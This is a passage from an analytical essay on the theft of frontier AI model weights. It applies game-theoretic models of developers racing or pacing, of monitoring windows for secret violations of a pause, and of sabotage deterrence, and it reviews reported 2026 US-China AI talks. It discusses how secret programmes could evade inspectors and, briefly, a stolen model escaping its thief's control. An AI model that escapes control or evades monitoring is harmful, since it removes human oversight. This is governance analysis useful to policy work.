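| Between the two boundaries | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.9. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, so the example falls in the middle region. By their formulas, pacing together is worth 16% more to each developer than racing together. But if its rival never slows down, a developer that is slightly ahead gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. So both race, although both would be better off pacing. An agreement in this region could work mainly by changing what each side expects of the other.

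If the danger is above the upper boundary, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even if the rival doesn't. Faster progress in safety also makes pacing easier. With *g* at 0.9, the boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2.

### Why level rivals can slow down

In the pacing pattern, a developer that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up. The leader has to let it catch up before the two can pace together at the slow speed, and the leader may prefer to race for a while first, or forever. A theft has already erased the victim's lead, so the victim has less to lose by slowing down. Neither side has an advantage to defend, and each knows that speeding up would start a race. One strategy that supports pacing is to stay slow as long as the rival does and to race forever if the rival ever speeds up.

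Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the opposite because its teams choose only once, whereas the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model constantly watch each other and respond immediately.

Even when rivals are closely matched, they pause only if capability is not too far above the safety threshold. Past a certain cutoff, waiting for safety to catch up would take so long, and be so dangerous in the meantime, that both prefer to race. The theft of a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe could put both sides past that cutoff.

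In the game, both developers also have the same top speed and safety threshold. A victim with far more chips than the thief would soon regain a lead to defend. A thief that took only the weights would lack the victim's safety knowledge, so its threshold would be lower. The game models firms that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

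### Hidden progress

Everything so far assumes that each side can see the other's capability. But real developers use models internally for months before releasing them, and one that has stolen a model has more reason than most to hide its capability.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it where the rival can see it. A developer that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it never catches up. If the risk is low, pacing fails at any lag. If the risk is intermediate, pacing is an equilibrium only when the lag is no longer than a critical value, and if the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at any lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

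With the settings above and a constant risk, their formula gives a critical lag of about seven months if one unit of time is a year. If the effective disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the critical lag falls to about one month. These figures are illustrative and assume that developers care very little about the distant future, but they show how sensitive pacing is to secrecy when the danger is only moderate.

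Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal research. An honest developer might accept that, but a thief might not, because it would have to let the evaluators see the stolen model.

### The time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time a country would have to detect and respond to a rival's secret violation of a mutual pause before losing its position. For the leading country, Gan takes this response window to be the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting development.

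Let *G* be the capability gap when the leader stops and *a* the speed of the follower's own research. The follower also learns from the leader through publications, distillation and the like, which closes a share *c* of the remaining gap each month. The gap therefore shrinks by *a* + *cG* a month, and the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*c*) × ln(1 + *cG*/*a*).

Catching up takes longer than the lead suggests because the follower learns more slowly from the leader as the gap closes and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Gan bases the numbers on the AI Futures Project's estimates. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, *cG*/*a* is 3.9 and *c* is about 0.13, so about 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader.

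A pause has to be worth keeping for both countries. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and both end up with 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

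If monitoring exposes a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of doing so within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. This limits *m* to 0.056 a month, a rate at which monitoring takes 18 months on average to expose a secret programme. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

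The window also shrinks during the pause, because both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a secret programme would move faster the later it began. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, dropping below the critical value at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries could not agree.

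The minimum level of monitoring deters cheating because a side that cheats would not gain on average, even though it would still have a 68% chance of succeeding.

### How a theft shortens the window

A theft closes part of the gap before any pause begins. As an illustration, the table extends Gan's constant-speed formula to thefts of different sizes. The third column gives the longest that monitoring could take, on average, to expose a secret programme and still deter cheating.

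| Share of the gap the theft closes | Catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that deters | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| Half | 8.2 months | 21 months | Yes |
| Two thirds | 6.3 months | 16 months | No |
| Five sixths | 3.8 months | 10 months | No |

A theft that closes five sixths of the gap leaves about 3.8 months of it, well under the critical window. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be about 3.4 months, so an agreement would still be possible at first.

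The comparison is rough because Gan uses the 6.89 months with a version of the model in which research speeds up over time. Running that version with the same theft and the paper's published settings gives about 4.2 months, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the simplification. It depends much more on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, whose values Gan chose for illustration. The loss that matters in the model is being overtaken. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to AI that beats top experts.

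Stealing the weights doesn't give the thief the victim's research speed, so the table leaves *a* unchanged. If the stolen model helped the thief double its research speed, the catch-up time after a five-sixths theft would fall from 3.8 months to about 2.1.

The theft also changes which precautions help the leader most. Before the theft, cutting the follower's own research by 10% or cutting what it learns from the leader by 10% would each add about 0.6 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. After the theft, the cut in research adds about nine days, and the cut in learning adds two or three. Limiting the follower's chips would therefore help the leader more than keeping its own methods more secret.

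The weights themselves must still be kept secret. During a pause, the leader's best model sits unchanged for months or years, and a thief that copied it would close the whole gap at once. Inspectors looking for secret training runs wouldn't notice the theft, because it wouldn't involve one. A pause between rivals who can steal from each other therefore needs strong security on both sides as well as monitoring.

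### When the theft leaves the two sides level

If the thief catches up completely, *G* and the window are both zero. Gan treats equal rivals separately because a secret advance by either would immediately put it ahead. If even the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could prevent cheating.

A very small lead probably isn't decisive, so Gan asks how large a lead a side that cheats would need to win. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, equal rivals can't sustain a pause. The pause can last until month 5.7 if the cheater needs a nine-month lead, and until month 12.4 if it needs a 12-month lead.

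Gan's results look much worse for level rivals than Fudenberg and Koh's, but the two models differ mainly in how much a small lead is worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a lead brings somewhat higher profits as long as no disaster occurs, whereas in Gan's, passing the rival can settle the contest. A theft that left two companies level in a market with room for both would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game, while two states that feared a decisive military advantage would be closer to Gan's.

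### The problem of confessing

To join a verified agreement, a thief would have to show inspectors the model it denies having. An honest rival would also have trouble, because it can't prove that it has no copy, but opening its computers to inspectors would risk only its own secrets. A thief that opened its computers might face sanctions, prosecutions and a demand to delete the weights. Even if it deleted them, nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy.

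Gan's game leaves out what a thief would lose by confessing. Without a theft, a country that joins the pause gets a payoff of 1.64 after paying for monitoring, compared with 1.0 for a race, so it would stay out if confessing reduced its payoff by more than 0.64. After a theft that closes five sixths of the gap, and with monitoring at half the price, that margin is only about 0.13. Even a mild punishment for the theft would then outweigh what the thief gains from the agreement, and it would stay out.

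The victim also has reason to be secretive, because an accusation could reveal how it discovered the theft, and inspections of its data centres could help the thief steal more. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten security. Gan cites their argument and notes that the game leaves out this danger, since it counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

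An amnesty might make confessing less damaging for the thief. But forgiving one theft to get an agreement makes the next theft more attractive, and the thief may not trust the offer. The proposals below avoid these problems to different degrees.

### Sharing safety methods with the thief

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain like the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which countries with a dangerous technology share knowledge with others that agree to limits. After a theft, the thief already has the capability, but the victim could still offer its safety methods.

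The earlier example of a hurried thief suggests that this could help even without an agreement. If the victim's methods let testing reduce the risk twice as fast, a thief that counts only its own losses would test for 1.6 months instead of 2.0, yet its chance of an accident would fall from 19% to 10%.

Gan's model gives a similar result. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the follower keeps racing, and both countries eventually reach AI that beats top experts. The chance of catastrophe is then 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. Matched safety research could also help an agreement last. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. That is still longer than the 3.8 months left after a five-sixths theft, but if monitoring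 cost half as much, the window would drop to about 2.7 months, short enough for a pause to begin.

An important advantage is that nobody has to admit the theft. The victim can publish a flaw in its own model, along with a way to repair it, and the thief can use the repair in private.

Publishing how the victim's safeguards work may help other people defeat them. Gan assumes that safety knowledge doesn't speed up a country's progress, but the AI Futures Project expects most research to advance safety and capabilities together. If so, publishing might also give away part of the lead the victim is trying to rebuild. The victim would do best to share narrow repairs and test procedures before general methods for controlling a model. A thief might ignore what the victim shares, though it would have a reason to use it if it suffered accidents of its own.

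### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the AI Futures Project also outlines how a threat against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

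A harsher punishment makes a pause easier to enforce in Gan's game. If the payoff for a country caught advancing secretly were 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to 4.4. The payoff would have to drop to about −0.5 for a pause to survive a five-sixths theft. These extensions assume that the victim would carry out the threat, even though doing so might start a war, and that an attack would succeed.

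The threat works better against a large training run than against a stolen copy. A training run needs a great many chips in places a rival can probably find. A thief can store the weights on disconnected drives in several countries, so destroying one data centre leaves the other copies intact. Running the model for a few chosen purposes also takes far less hardware than training it.

A threat can also make the thief less careful. A thief that expects an attack has reason to use the model before losing it, just as Cold War powers had reason to fire exposed missiles before they were destroyed. In the illustration of the hurried thief, a 10% chance each month of losing the model would cut testing from 2.0 months to 1.0 and raise the accepted chance of an accident from 19% to 31%. A false alarm would be worse, since the victim might attack a rival that had stolen nothing.

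Advances in technology may also make deterrence temporary, a point Gan credits to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025). Threats of sabotage seem more useful for discouraging a thief from building a more powerful successor than for controlling the copy it already has.

### Rules that ignore where a model came from

An agreement could apply to every model above a certain capability, however its owner obtained it. The two countries might agree to test all such models before using them, to limit the computing power used to build stronger ones, or to pause development. The thief would then have to declare its chips and how it uses them, but not where its software came from.

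Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040, relies partly on checks that don't require anyone to explain how they got a model. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. The plan also calls for transparent research, which would be harder for a thief to accept.

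Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave inspectors an inventory of its nuclear material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not admit until 1993 that the country had built bombs and dismantled them. Inspectors could start counting the material before that admission. However, South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs, and enriched uranium, unlike a file, cannot be copied.

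Testing is harder to agree on than counting chips, because evaluators who examine the thief's model might recognise it as stolen. The two sides could appoint evaluators who report only whether a model passed. The victim would have to accept that these evaluators might know about the theft and not report it. It might agree if it cared more about how the thief used the model than about proving the theft.

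Limits on training are probably the easiest to verify, but they are the least relevant to the stolen copy, which is already trained. They would restrict development of the next model, and so protect both sides from the race that might follow the theft. Rules about using the copy would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know what ordinary-looking computers are doing. A small secret operation, such as an intelligence service looking for software flaws, could easily escape detection.

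The victim might also object that such an agreement rewards the thief, which keeps the stolen model and the position it gained from it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's game, once the rivals are level, what each would gain from pacing doesn't depend on how they became level. The victim could accept the limits for its own protection and still pursue the theft through courts or sanctions, as long as the penalties didn't drive the thief out of the agreement.

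Of the three approaches, neutral rules have the best chance of restraining a state that steals a model. Shared safety methods would be a useful addition and wouldn't require a signed agreement. Both approaches still depend on the two governments being willing to negotiate.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments began setting up a way to discuss AI dangers in September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security and came despite American accusations of AI theft.

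Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to create the channel, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

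Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest form of sharing safety methods. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

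Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but didn't go into what superintelligence means, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. By 28 November neither government had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

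As officials have described them, none of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared minimum requirements of this kind could cover stolen models without mentioning them, if they also applied to models a government uses in secret.

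The alert channel could be useful after a theft even in its present vague form. If a stolen model escaped the thief's control, the thief's government could warn the other side about a dangerous model without saying where it came from. The victim could use the same channel to warn of a flaw it had just discovered in its own model. It is uncertain whether either would send a warning, because doing so might confirm the theft and the other side might suspect a trick.

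Chips are the largest gap, because both Gan's analysis and Plan A rely on knowing how much computing power each side has, but the September talks set aside the most contentious question about chips. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. The tighter restrictions may slow a Chinese thief, but they also give China a reason to hide chips that inspectors would need to count.

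### Thieves outside any agreement

A criminal group wouldn't take part in talks between governments or join their agreement. It has no declared data centres for inspectors to visit and no future benefits that a rival could withhold. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing depends on the threat that the other side will start to race, which means little to a group that isn't trying to build the next frontier model. Sabotage might work against the group's servers if someone could find them.

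A theft by criminals needn't by itself start a race between states, because it doesn't advance the frontier and brings the victim's rivals no closer to catching up unless they buy the weights. If a rival does buy them, a neutral rule would cover that buyer if it is a state or company that has accepted the rule.

Governments could still agree to act together against such groups. Each could promise to arrest people who steal or sell weights on its territory, to deny them computing power, and to warn the other when a stolen model comes up for sale. Both countries would benefit, since a criminal with a capable hacking model may attack either one. This would be ordinary police cooperation, but it would fail if a government protected the thieves because it wanted to buy what they had stolen.
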